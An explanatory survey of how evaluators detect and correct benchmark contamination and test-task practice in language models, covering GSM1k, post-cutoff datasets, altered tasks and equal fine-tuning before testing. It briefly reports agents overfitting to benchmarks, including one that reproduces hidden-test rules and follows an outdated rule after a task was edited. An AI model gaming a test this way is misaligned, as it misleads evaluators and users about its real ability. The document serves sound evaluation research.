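An evaluator can test the model on items it can't have seen instead of searching for traces of training data. If a high score depends on having seen the items, the model should score lower on new ones of the same kind and difficulty. This method needs only the model's answers. The hard part is matching the difficulty, because even an uncontaminated model will score lower on a slightly harder test and so look contaminated.

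### Building a matched test

The best-documented example is GSM1k, a private counterpart of GSM8K from the data company Scale AI. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024), in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, built it in four steps:

1. Write to the same specification. Annotators looked at three GSM8K problems with about the same number of solution steps, then wrote a new problem with that many steps, using only basic arithmetic. They used no language model, which avoids the bias of machine-written reference sets.
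2. Check the answers. Other annotators solved each problem without seeing the intended answer, and the team discarded any problem on which the two answers differed. Of 2,108 problems, 1,375 survived this check and a final audit.
3. Match other features that affect difficulty. The new problems tended to have larger answers, and models find large numbers harder. The team removed problems until the answers were about as large as in GSM8K, which left 1,205.
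4. Compare the difficulty of the two sets, using people and models that can't have memorized either.

For the last step, 19 annotators looked at groups of five problems, four from GSM8K and one from GSM1k, and tried to pick out the one from GSM1k. They were right 21.8% of the time. Guessing would give 20%, so the difference could easily be chance. Another 14 people solved as many problems as they could in 15 minutes. They averaged 4.07 from GSM8K and 4.36 from GSM1k, so the new set may be slightly easier, but 14 people are too few to rule out a modest difference in either direction.

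Zhang and colleagues also tested GPT-2 and GPT-NeoX-20B, whose training data is older than GSM8K, and found little difference between their scores on GSM8K and GSM1k. This is weak evidence that the two sets are equally hard, because both models solve very few problems of this kind. The main results are better evidence. Many models, both strong and weak, scored about the same on the two sets, and the Claude models did slightly better on GSM1k. If GSM1k were harder, their scores should have dropped too.

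A matched test also has to stay private. The team didn't publish GSM1k at first, but they had to send the questions to outside companies to test commercial models. They held back a few finished problems in case the others leaked that way. They also promised to publish the whole set by June 2025, so evaluators can't assume it is new to current models.

### How many new items are enough

Suppose a model scores 70% on the old test and the evaluator wants to detect a fall to 65%. With scores p₁ and p₂ on sets of n₁ and n₂ items, the standard error of the difference is

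SE = √[p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂]

At the usual 5% false-alarm rate, a drop counts as significant if it exceeds 1.96 standard errors. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point drop, the evaluator needs five points to equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. If both sets have n items, this gives

n = 2.8² × (0.70 × 0.30 + 0.65 × 0.35) / 0.05² ≈ 1,370

GSM8K has only 1,319 test problems, so the new set would need about 1,425. The table shows the chance of detecting the same drop with new sets of other sizes.

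| New items, compared with 1,319 old ones | Chance of detecting a real fall from 70% to 65% |
|---|---|
| 200 | 28% |
| 500 | 52% |
| 1,205 (the size of GSM1k) | 76% |
| 1,425 | 80% |
| 3,000 | 90% |

An evaluator who writes 200 new problems and finds no significant drop has therefore learned little. Testing on altered versions of the old items can be more efficient, because the evaluator can compare each item with its altered version. If the model gets 12% of items right only in the original form and 7% only in the altered form, about 590 pairs are enough to detect the five-point difference.

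The standard error measures only chance variation. If the new set is two points harder than the old one, adding more items won't remove that difference. The evaluator can estimate it by giving both sets to models that can't have trained on the old set, preferably models similar in ability to the suspect model. If these models' scores fall from 62% to 60% while the suspect model's score falls from 70% to 65%, the suspect model's excess drop is 5 − 2 = 3 points.

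### What GSM1k found

The largest drops from GSM8K to GSM1k were about 8 points. Almost every model in the Phi and Mistral families did worse on GSM1k, whatever its size or version. The Yi, Xwin, Gemma and CodeLlama families showed the same pattern to a lesser extent. Some little-known models near the top of a public leaderboard also scored substantially lower on GSM1k. The strongest models of the time, including those in the Gemini, GPT and Claude families, showed little or no drop.

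For a model that scores around 70%, the standard error of the difference is about 1.8 points. An 8-point drop is well beyond chance, but a drop of two or three points in a single model could easily be chance. The consistent pattern within a family is stronger evidence than most of the individual results.

A model whose score drops on new problems may still be able to reason. Phi-2's score fell by 6 points, but it still solved over half of the new problems, about as many as Llama 2 70B, which is more than 25 times larger.

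Zhang and colleagues suggest two reasons why the strongest models' scores didn't fall. Their developers may have filtered the data more carefully, or the models may have been able to solve new problems even if they had trained on GSM8K. They favor the second explanation because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a drop, and the company seems unlikely to have cleaned the data for only that model.

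Training data can be contaminated even if a model's score doesn't drop much on new items, because memorized answers add little to the score of a model that can already solve most of the problems. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 80% of the GSM8K test, but it also scored about 86% on the problems it didn't recite. If it would score about the same on new problems, its overall score of 91% would fall by only about five points.

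Zhang and colleagues also checked whether the models whose scores fell most were those that assigned the highest probability to the GSM8K test text. They calculated each model's average log probability per character of the text, which had a rank correlation of 0.36 with the size of the drop (p = 0.03). They call 0.36 an r² in the abstract but report it as the correlation itself in the analysis. If it is the correlation, log probability accounts for only about 13% of the variation in the models' ranks.

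Some models were exceptions. Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B-RL had one of the largest drops but assigned relatively low probability to the test text. Its developers had used synthetic data to train a reward model that judges each step of a solution, and this may have passed on information about GSM8K solutions without the problems themselves. The Llemma models assigned high probability to the text, but their scores hardly fell. Their public training corpus contains a very small number of GSM8K examples. Zhang and colleagues conclude that leaked items are probably only part of the explanation. Developers may also have trained on similar problems, or chosen the version of a model that scored best on the benchmark.

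### Datasets from before and after the training cutoff

An evaluator can avoid writing new items by using datasets released after a model's training cutoff, the date of the latest text in its training data. In *Task Contamination*, Li and Flanigan (2024) did this with 12 models, including five from the GPT-3 series and early open models such as OPT and LLaMA. They compared each model's accuracy on classification datasets with a majority baseline, the score from always giving the most common label.

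Models were much more likely to beat the baseline on datasets from before their cutoff, and the difference was significant at the 99% level. On later datasets, they rarely beat it by a significant margin. The cutoffs ranged from 2019 to 2022, so some datasets were new for one model and old for another. The pattern held when Li and Flanigan examined the models separately, which suggests that a dataset's age relative to the cutoff matters more than its absolute age.

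They interpret this as task contamination, a term that covers both task exposure and leaked test items. But other things also change with a dataset's date:

- Difficulty. Researchers often design new datasets to be hard for existing models. Li and Flanigan removed tasks known to be difficult and found no relationship between release year and the accuracy of models fine-tuned on each dataset (R² = 0.001). However, that measures how hard a task is after training on many examples. A task with specialized labels may be easy to learn from thousands of examples but hard to do from a short prompt.
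- Subject matter. The older datasets include familiar tests of inference and movie-review sentiment, while the newer ones include statements from the US central bank and legal wills.
- The number of datasets. Each model had only three to seven datasets from after its cutoff, so one or two unusual ones could affect its result.

A dataset's release date can also be misleading. The central bank dataset came out in 2023, after the GPT-3 models' cutoffs, but its creators had already tested GPT-3 models on it. Li and Flanigan suspect that OpenAI then used those inputs to update later versions, which did unusually well on the dataset.

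They also draw evidence from Spider, a test in which models turn questions into database queries. They counted how often each model's output exactly matched the official answer and found that this count had a correlation of 0.88 with the model's accuracy. They take this as strong evidence of contamination, but the reasoning is partly circular, since a model that writes more correct queries will also match more official answers.

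Li and Flanigan's results probably describe older models better than current ones. Most of the open models they tested scored barely above the majority baseline even on old datasets. Current models can clearly do new tasks, so a low score on new data is no longer normal.

### Tests that developers keep renewing

A new test may eventually need replacing too. OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a software engineering test, in August 2024 and stopped using it in February 2026. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (2026) gives leakage into training data and flawed tests as the reasons, and recommends SWE-bench Pro instead.

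Some researchers instead renew their tests regularly. An early example, *LatestEval* (Li, Guerin and Lin, 2023), built reading-comprehension questions from recent research papers, BBC news and software documentation. A program found a key fact in each passage, removed the sentence containing it, and asked the model to infer the fact from the rest. One week in July 2023 supplied over 3,600 usable texts. GPT-4 helped write the questions, which made the test easier to renew but may have introduced errors.

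A current example works without questions or answers. Tan, Li and Shen (2026), in *Uncheatable Eval*, collected 7,000 new texts in July 2026, covering fiction, news, encyclopedia articles, scientific papers and code, and measured how well 80 base models predicted them. A model that predicts a text well can also compress it well, so they report the compression rate:

compression rate = 100 × (−log₂ p(text)) / (8 × number of bytes)

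For example, a 1,000-byte article is 8,000 bits. If the model's predictions let a program encode it in 480 bits, the compression rate is 6%. Gemma-4-31B had the best average among the larger models at 6.00%, compared with 6.79% for OLMo-3-32B.

Practice with test questions should give a model little advantage here because the texts are ordinary prose and code. It could even be a disadvantage, since training on exercises alone made Skywork-13B worse at predicting web text. But the compression rate doesn't directly measure whether a model can solve a problem. It correlates strongly with MMLU accuracy (−0.88, where a lower rate means better compression), but larger models do better on both. An evaluator could use the correlation to find models whose MMLU scores are much higher than expected from their compression rates. Such a model might have trained on test items, or just had more practice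 with multiple-choice questions.

Tan and colleagues don't guarantee that their texts are absent from training data. Developers may give incomplete information about training cutoffs, and a newly published text may repeat an older one. The texts also become public, so later models can be trained on them. The August texts may be easier to predict than the July ones, so to compare models from different months, the evaluator has to run the older models again on the new texts.

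### Altered tasks

Altering existing items takes less work than writing new ones. A program can put new numbers into a math problem each time it tests a model, so that no exact item repeats. Zhang and colleagues object that this covers only a tiny part of the possible problems, because the structure stays the same. An evaluator can also change what a task asks for, so that a memorized solution is wrong.

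MaxxBench, which Gavin Lo and Justin Lo released in October 2026, does this for software engineering. It changes the requirements or starting code of 89 tasks from DeepSWE, a benchmark for coding agents, and updates the solutions and tests to match. One change, for example, requires lowercase filenames. According to the research group Epoch AI, DeepSWE's creators wrote its tasks from scratch and never submitted the solutions to the software projects involved, which limits contamination.

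*Benchleaking Is Accelerating* includes a repeat of the comparison with two recent agents. The last column of the table is a calculation explained below.

| Agent | Original tasks | Altered tasks | Drop | Original score × 0.82 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 75.8% | 62.5% | 13.3 | 62.2% |
| Kimi-K3.1-Pro | 83.8% | 68.0% | 15.8 | 68.7% |

The drops are unlikely to be due to chance. The agents tried each original task four times and each altered task twice. Even if the repeated attempts added no information, the drops would be about 1.9 and 2.5 standard errors, and comparing each task with its altered version should make the result more precise. The researchers suggest that the agents have overfit to the benchmark.

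But the altered tasks may be harder. An extra requirement gives an agent one more way to fail, and the person who updates the tests may introduce mistakes. The researchers report no check of difficulty with people or clean models. Suppose the changes caused any agent, familiar with the tasks or not, to fail 18% of the tasks it would otherwise have solved. Multiplying the original scores by 0.82 gives the last column, which is within a point of both results. The changes alone could therefore explain the lower scores, without any overfitting.

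A better design would also make the same changes to a second group of new, unpublished tasks. If scores on these also fall by about 15 points, the changes make tasks harder. If they fall by only 5, familiarity with the original tasks probably accounts for most of the drop on MaxxBench. Testing an agent from before DeepSWE's release would also help.

The type of mistake can reveal more than the number of failures. For example, Kimi K3.1 tends to write out rules from a benchmark's hidden tests. According to *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, when Joachim Schaeffer and Tilman Räuker edited a task to contradict one of these rules, the agent kept following the old one. If the edit had only made the task harder, that wouldn't easily explain this mistake. MaxxBench would provide stronger evidence if its creators counted how often agents submit a solution that fits the original task instead of the altered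 one.

### Why new items don't remove the benefit of practice

A model's score on an old test can be divided into three parts: what it would score without practice on the task (b), the gain from practice (e), and the gain from having seen the test items (r). On equally hard new items of the same kind, only the last part disappears:

old score = b + e + r

new score = b + e

The difference is r, so the comparison doesn't measure e. In the Index experiment, for example, instruction data more than doubled the GSM8K score. If none of that data came from the test, both versions of the model should score about the same on GSM1k as on GSM8K. An evaluator would correctly find no score inflation in either, but would still not know that only one had been trained on instruction data.

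A model's score can fall on a new test set even if no test item leaked. For example, a developer who generates thousands of close imitations of GSM8K may teach a model habits that work on GSM8K but less well on problems by other writers. This may explain some of the drops on GSM1k, so a drop shows that the old score was too high but doesn't identify the cause.

Newer data doesn't solve this problem either. *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi, 2026) tested six forecasting models, which are trained on large collections of time series, such as temperatures or website visits, and predict how a series will continue. The test data came from 2026, after all six models had been released, so none could have trained on it. But one family, Google's TimesFM, had trained mostly on earlier Wikipedia page views.

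They ranked the six models on each series. The TimesFM models ranked an average of 0.53 places above Amazon's Chronos models on Wikipedia page views, but only 0.09 places above them on weather, air quality, electricity and exchange rates. All the models predicted the same series, so the difficulty of the series can't explain why TimesFM's lead was larger on Wikipedia.

The effect is modest. For a random Wikipedia series and a random series from another domain, TimesFM's lead would be larger on the Wikipedia series only about 56% of the time, ignoring ties. Naser Moghadasi and Ghaderi also caution that the association, found in one domain, may have another cause, and that language models may behave differently. Still, a search of the training data would correctly have found no test items, even though the test would have favored models trained on that kind of data. The researchers recommend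 holding out whole domains as well as dates, which evaluators can do only if developers disclose which domains they trained on.

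## Comparing models fairly when exposure cannot be undone

New test items remove the advantage of having seen the old ones, but a model that has practiced a task will still do better on any new test of that task. An evaluator can't undo the practice, but can give every model the same practice before testing so that the unprepared ones catch up. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2025) tried this on 56 base models in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, where they call task exposure "training on the test task".

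### Newer and older models at equal compute

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues divided the models, which have between 70 million and 70 billion parameters, into those trained before November 2023 and those trained after. Around that time, technical reports began to mention instruction data in pre-training, including those for Qwen, Olmo 1.7 and MAP-Neo. The developers of Gemma and Llama 3 chose their data mixes by testing candidate mixes on benchmarks, which can favor test-like data even if no one adds it on purpose.

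The models also differ in how much computation went into training them, which strongly affects scores. To compare models at equal compute, the team fitted this regression for each benchmark:

A = α max(0, log C − c_e) + θN + r + ε

- A is the model's accuracy.
- C is its pre-training compute, estimated as 6 × parameters × training tokens.
- c_e is the point, on the log scale, at which models begin to do better than guessing. Below it, the first term is zero.
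- α is how fast accuracy rises with log compute after that point.
- N is 1 for a newer model and 0 for an older one.
- θ is the average lead of newer models over older ones with the same compute.
- r is the accuracy of random guessing, which is 25% on MMLU and practically zero on GSM8K.
- ε is the variation that the other terms don't explain.

The team estimated θ twice, first for the models as released and then after fine-tuning them all on the same task data. For MMLU, this data was about 100,000 multiple-choice questions from the training sets of other benchmarks. For GSM8K, it was about 600,000 math problems from two public collections, MetaMathQA and Orca-Math. Each model was fine-tuned for three passes over the data. Even for math, this came to only 600 million tokens, or 0.03% of the tokens used to pre-train Llama 2.

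| Groups compared at equal compute | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Newer and older models, as released | 7.3 points | 19.1 points |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.5, not significant | 0.5, not significant |
| Older models with and without added practice | 8.6 points | 22.3 points |
| The same, after equal fine-tuning | 0.6, not significant | 0.6, not significant |

The newer models' lead disappeared because the older ones gained much more from the fine-tuning. Some older models had scored at about chance level and improved by more than ten points. The original lead was also about the size one would expect from instruction data, which added 7.5 points on MMLU and 16 on GSM8K in the Index pair of runs.

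The last two rows of the table are a control that uses only older models. The team fine-tuned copies of these models once on the task data, which gave the copies a lead over the originals much like that of the newer models. They then fine-tuned both the copies and the originals, and the lead vanished. The method can therefore remove an advantage known to come from training on the task data.

A classifier trained to tell older models from newer ones using only compute and benchmark score was right 65% of the time for MMLU and 74% for GSM8K. When the older models were first trained on 64,000 task examples, its accuracy fell to about 52%, close to the 50% expected from guessing.

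A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real. In a related analysis in the appendix, the standard error of the remaining GSM8K difference is 3.2 points, so the data are compatible with a real difference of about 6 points in either direction. The MMLU estimate is more precise, with a standard error of 0.9.

The result also applies only to models with equal training compute. Many newer models were trained with more, so they can still be better. Some also need much less compute to run. Llama 3 8B performs about as well as Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of compute to train but is almost nine times larger.

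### Recall or practice with the format

To test whether the newer models led because they had memorized test items, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues evaluated all the models on ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag in two formats. The cloze format scores each answer as a continuation without listing the options, while the multiple-choice format lists the options with letters. The table shows the difference between newer and older models at equal compute.

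| Benchmark | Cloze | Multiple choice | Multiple choice, after equal fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.1 points | 12.0 points | 1.4 points |
| HellaSwag | 1.2 points | 11.4 points | 0.9 points |

Only the differences in the middle column are significant. The reverse experiment gave a matching result. When the team put MMLU into the cloze format, the newer models' lead shrank from about 7 points to 0.8.

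The questions and answers are the same in both formats. If the newer models had memorized the answers, they should also have assigned them higher probability as continuations, and their lead should have appeared in the cloze format too. It did not, which suggests that the newer models were mainly better at choosing from a list.

Fine-tuning on other questions helped the older models catch up, though it wouldn't have taught them the leaked answers. This makes it unlikely that the lead comes mainly from models that memorized leaked items in the lettered form and recall them only when they see the letters. Together, the two results are good evidence that practice with the format explains most of the average lead. They don't rule out contamination in any individual model, because one with a leaked test could easily go unnoticed in the average.

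For multiple-choice tests of knowledge, switching to the cloze format is thus a partial remedy that needs no training. It doesn't help with tests like GSM8K, which require a written solution.

Results on five harder benchmarks were more mixed. The organizers of a public leaderboard had chosen two of them, GPQA and MuSR, partly because they thought current models were uncontaminated on them. Newer models still led by 1.4 and 1.5 points, and giving all models the same fine-tuning reduced both differences to 0.2 or less. A benchmark with no leaked items can therefore still favor models trained on similar tasks.

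On two others, the newer models kept a significant lead, though it fell from 3.6 to 2.4 points on MMLU-Pro and from 1.6 to 1.3 on the hardest MATH problems. MMLU-Pro has ten options per question, while the fine-tuning questions mostly had four. When the team cut each question to four options, fine-tuning reduced the lead from 4.9 points to 1.6, which was no longer significant, so the fine-tuning data probably has to match the test's format fairly closely.

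### What happens to rankings

Giving every model the same fine-tuning changed MMLU ranks by 4.8 places on average, and by 16 for one model. As released, Qwen 1.5, which had instruction data in its pre-training, looked clearly better than Llama 2 and Pythia, an older research family that did no better than guessing. After the fine-tuning, all three families followed about the same curve of accuracy against compute.

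The adjustment also made some emergent abilities appear less suddenly. An ability is called emergent if small models show no sign of it and larger ones abruptly do. On MMLU, the older models began to beat guessing at about 1.3 × 10²² training operations. After 64,000 practice examples, they did so with about a twentieth of that compute. Evidently, some of the smaller models had already learned some of the answers but couldn't handle the format.

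Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, extended the method to 61 models and 24 benchmarks. (This is not the Zhang who led the GSM1k work.) They fine-tuned every model on each benchmark's own training data, then used Kendall's τ to measure how closely the benchmarks' rankings of the models matched. Kendall's τ is the share of model pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. Fine-tuning raised the average τ from 0.52 to 0.76, which means the share of pairs that two benchmarks put in the same order rose from about 76% to 88%.

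Agreement doesn't prove that a ranking is right, and the team had excluded six benchmarks for problems such as fine-tuning failing to help more than a fifth of the models. The team found more convincing evidence by also ranking the models by how well they predicted texts from 2025, which none could have trained on. The average τ between these rankings and the benchmark rankings rose from 0.48 with the original scores to 0.74 with the adjusted ones. Since predicting ordinary text requires no practice with questions, this suggests that the adjusted scores reflect something more general than test preparation.

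### Reasoning models

These studies used models that weren't trained to reason at length, most of them released in 2024 or earlier. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026) applied the idea to reasoning models. It compared the base model Qwen2.5-Math-7B with versions that other researchers had fine-tuned for mathematical reasoning.

Many benchmarks have no training data, so Wang and Heckel prepared the models on the test questions, without the answers. Each model first learned the format through reinforcement learning on a single problem with a known answer. It then answered each test question 32 times and was rewarded for answers that matched its most common one. To check for overfitting, they prepared models on half of MATH-500, and the models did almost as well on the other half.

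In the original reports, the fine-tuned versions led the base model by an average of 27 points, but the lead nearly disappeared after equal preparation. DeepSeek-R1-Distill, which had been trained on the output of a much stronger model, was an exception and stayed ahead. Wang and Heckel conclude that many reported gains in reasoning come from familiarity with the task.

One reason for caution about this result is that the scores before preparation came from other teams' papers, while Wang and Heckel measured the later ones themselves. They capped answers at 3,072 tokens in their tests, which may have held back models that write long solutions. Recall could also have helped the base model catch up, since Wu and colleagues found that it could complete more than half of the MATH-500 problems from memory. The check on the other half wouldn't reveal this if the model had memorized both halves.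 But gaps also shrank for Llama models, so recall is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

### A procedure for evaluators

1. Choose the task data. It should match the test in skill, format and number of options. The benchmark's own training split is convenient if it has one. The choice can matter a lot. When Wang and Heckel fine-tuned a small Qwen model on 1,000 examples from each of four reasoning datasets, its MATH-500 accuracy varied by more than 16% depending on the dataset. It is safer to repeat the comparison with a second dataset.
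2. Keep test items out. Search the task data for copies and paraphrases of the test, as one would search a training corpus. Otherwise the adjustment itself will contaminate every model.
3. Fine-tune every model equally. Use the same examples and the same number of passes, but try the same few learning rates for each model and choose the best on separate validation items. A single rate can be unfair. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found that their usual one lowered the scores of several newer models, so they used a smaller one for those.
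4. Check that the gains have leveled off. Test each model at several points during fine-tuning. Suppose Model A goes from 40% to 60% after 50,000 examples and to 64% after 100,000, while Model B goes from 58% to 65% and stays there. The gap has fallen from 18 points to 5 and then to 1, and A is still improving, so it needs more practice before the comparison is fair.
5. Report the scores before and after. The first score describes the model as people can use it today, and the second describes how well it does once prepared.

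The fourth step matters because the method assumes that practice eventually stops helping. If it doesn't, the extra practice from pre-training will still give a model an advantage after all the models are fine-tuned.

The main drawback is computing time. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues spent about 10,000 GPU hours on fine-tuning and about 400 on testing. For one small model on GSM8K, Wang and Heckel found that ordinary fine-tuning and testing took 32 times as long as testing alone, while their own method took 6.6 times as long. Zhang and colleagues argue that evaluators could save some of this time by using fewer benchmarks, since the adjusted rankings agree better from one benchmark to another.

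The evaluator also needs the model's weights or a service that fine-tunes it. Neither is available for many commercial models. A table can still include their scores, but it shouldn't rank them against other models' adjusted scores.

### What equal fine-tuning cannot repair

Fine-tuning on similar questions doesn't erase memorized test answers or give them to the other models. In the notation of the previous section, a score on the old test is b + e + r, where b is the score without practice, e the gain from practice and r the gain from having seen the items. If E is the gain from full practice, the two remedies combine like this:

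| | Old test items | New test items |
|---|---|---|
| Model as released | b + e + r | b + e |
| After equal fine-tuning | b + E + r | b + E |

Only new items and equal fine-tuning together remove both advantages. The table is a simplification, because fine-tuning can also change r. In Kocyigit and Yildirim's experiment, a leak that no longer affected the base models' scores raised scores by 2 to 4 points after fine-tuning. If new items aren't available, an evaluator can at least report the Anti-Hack score from *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* alongside the ordinary score.

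Experiments by Akter and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning may not fully make up for missed practice in pre-training. Their results seem to conflict with the study of 56 models, but those models had probably seen far less reasoning data. If one current model still leads another after equal fine-tuning, the lead could reflect general ability, a lasting benefit of early practice, or both.

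Developers can tailor an agent to a benchmark without changing the model's parameters. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026), a study of the agent benchmark CORE-Bench, describes how they adjust prompts, tools, time limits and error handling after watching an agent fail on a fixed set of tasks. Fine-tuning the models equally won't cancel the effect of these changes. The researchers checked for this tailoring by building a separate set of tasks outside the original distribution.

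### Is practicing for the test legitimate?

Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues say that training on the test task is not malpractice. They compare it to training at high altitude, which gave runners an advantage at the 1968 Olympics in Mexico City. The organizers let everyone train that way rather than banning it, and it became a normal way to prepare. A ban on task exposure would be even harder to enforce, since outsiders can't reliably detect what a model was trained on. Most people also adapt a base model before using it, so they have little reason to care how it performs before adaptation.

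Other researchers use harsher words. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (2026) classifies deliberately training on benchmark datasets as leaderboard manipulation. *How Much Do Large Language Model Cheat on Evaluation?* (2025) treats both contamination with test items and "biased overtraining" on a task as ways to deceive an evaluation.

*Don't Claim Benchmark-Oriented Optimization Improves General Coding Capability* (2026) gives evidence that gains from optimizing for a benchmark often don't carry over to other work. Models optimized for SWE-bench scored much higher on it than their base models, but they generally did no better on LiveCodeBench, another coding test, or on new tasks the researchers built around the web framework Django. The researchers also fine-tuned six models for particular kinds of coding task. All six improved at the kind they were trained on but showed no consistent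 gain on the others. A company that picked a coding assistant by its SWE-bench score, expecting similar gains on other work, could be disappointed.

The Olympic comparison is weakest here because a runner who wins at altitude has achieved the goal, while hardly anyone cares about MMLU for its own sake. People use the score to predict how a model will do on other things. Giving models equal practice makes the comparison between them fairer, but it does not make that prediction reliable, because every adjusted score comes from a model that has practiced for the test.

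The unadjusted score is a fair guide for someone who wants help with the practiced task, so "cheating" isn't quite the right word. But a developer who presents that score as evidence of ability on unfamiliar tasks is being deceptive.

Much of the dispute therefore depends on what the reader wants to know. Zhang (2026), in *One Simple Fix That Makes LLM Benchmark Rankings Actually Agree*, writes that direct scores show which model works best immediately, while adjusted scores show which is likely to adapt best to new data. Neither is enough for a user who has an unfamiliar task and doesn't plan to fine-tune, and who therefore needs results on tasks that none of the models were trained on. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a control benchmark from the same field, on which the model already scores well above chance. If the main score rises and the control score doesn't, the gain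 is probably narrow.

Equal fine-tuning could also change what developers do. *Leaderboard Incentives* models a benchmark as a game in which each developer can put resources into test-specific training. Under ordinary testing, the game has no Nash equilibrium, meaning that whatever the developers choose, at least one could gain by changing only its own choice. If the organizer tunes every model before testing, then under mild conditions there is exactly one equilibrium, and in it the models are ranked by their underlying quality. Developers gain less from their own test-specific training when every model will be tuned anyway. The proof applies to a simplified game, and a real organizer would also need to ensure that the tuning was thorough enough.

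### How to word a held-out claim

A careful held-out claim specifies what was held out, from which stage of training, and how this was checked. *From Task Affinities to Optimal Allocations* (2026), a paper on choosing fine-tuning data, is a useful example. It distinguishes related tasks from leaked test items and reports searching about six million training and validation examples from 309 tasks for overlap with its benchmarks. It also cites the developers of Flan, who removed 44 tasks related to MMLU so that they could call MMLU held out, though that claim covers only Flan's fine-tuning data.

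"Decontaminated" also needs a definition. According to the same paper, the developers of Tulu 3, a set of openly documented tuned models, exclude a training dataset if it overlaps with more than 2% of their evaluation suite. A dataset below that threshold could still contain test items unless the developers also remove the individual matches, which their software can do.

*Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) found that models trained by reinforcement learning on a benchmark's training split did almost as well on the test split as models trained on the test split itself. When the two splits are that similar, a model's test score is weak evidence of how far its ability extends, even if the model never saw the test items.

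| What the evaluator has established | Suitable wording |
|---|---|
| The fine-tuning data contains no examples of the task; nobody has checked the pre-training data | "Held out of fine-tuning; earlier exposure unknown" |
| The full training data contains the benchmark's training split but no test items | "Held-out items from a practiced dataset" |
| The full training data contains similar datasets but not this one | "Held-out dataset; practiced task" |
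| The full training data contains nothing of this kind | "Held-out task" |
| The corpus is closed, and probes found no leak | "No leak found by these methods; exposure unknown" |

A complete statement of results might look like this, with invented models and figures:

> We tested the base models M and K on GSM8K with eight solved examples in the prompt. M's developer reports using GSM8K's training split in the decay phase and removing test items with a 13-token search, which we could not repeat. M has therefore trained on the dataset and the task but, according to its developer, not on the test items. K's developer does not describe its training data, so we do not know whether K has seen any of these. As released, M scored 72% and K 61%. On 1,425 new problems of matched difficulty, they scored 71% and 60%, so we found no sign that either score depends on memorized items. We then fine-tuned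 both models on the same 200,000 math problems, after searching these for test items. Using 200,000 problems instead of 100,000 added less than half a point to either score. After fine-tuning, M scored 77% and K 76% on the new problems, a difference that could be due to chance. M is the better choice for grade-school math without further training. We found no evidence that it would remain better after fine-tuning, and we did not test either model on a task we know is new to it.
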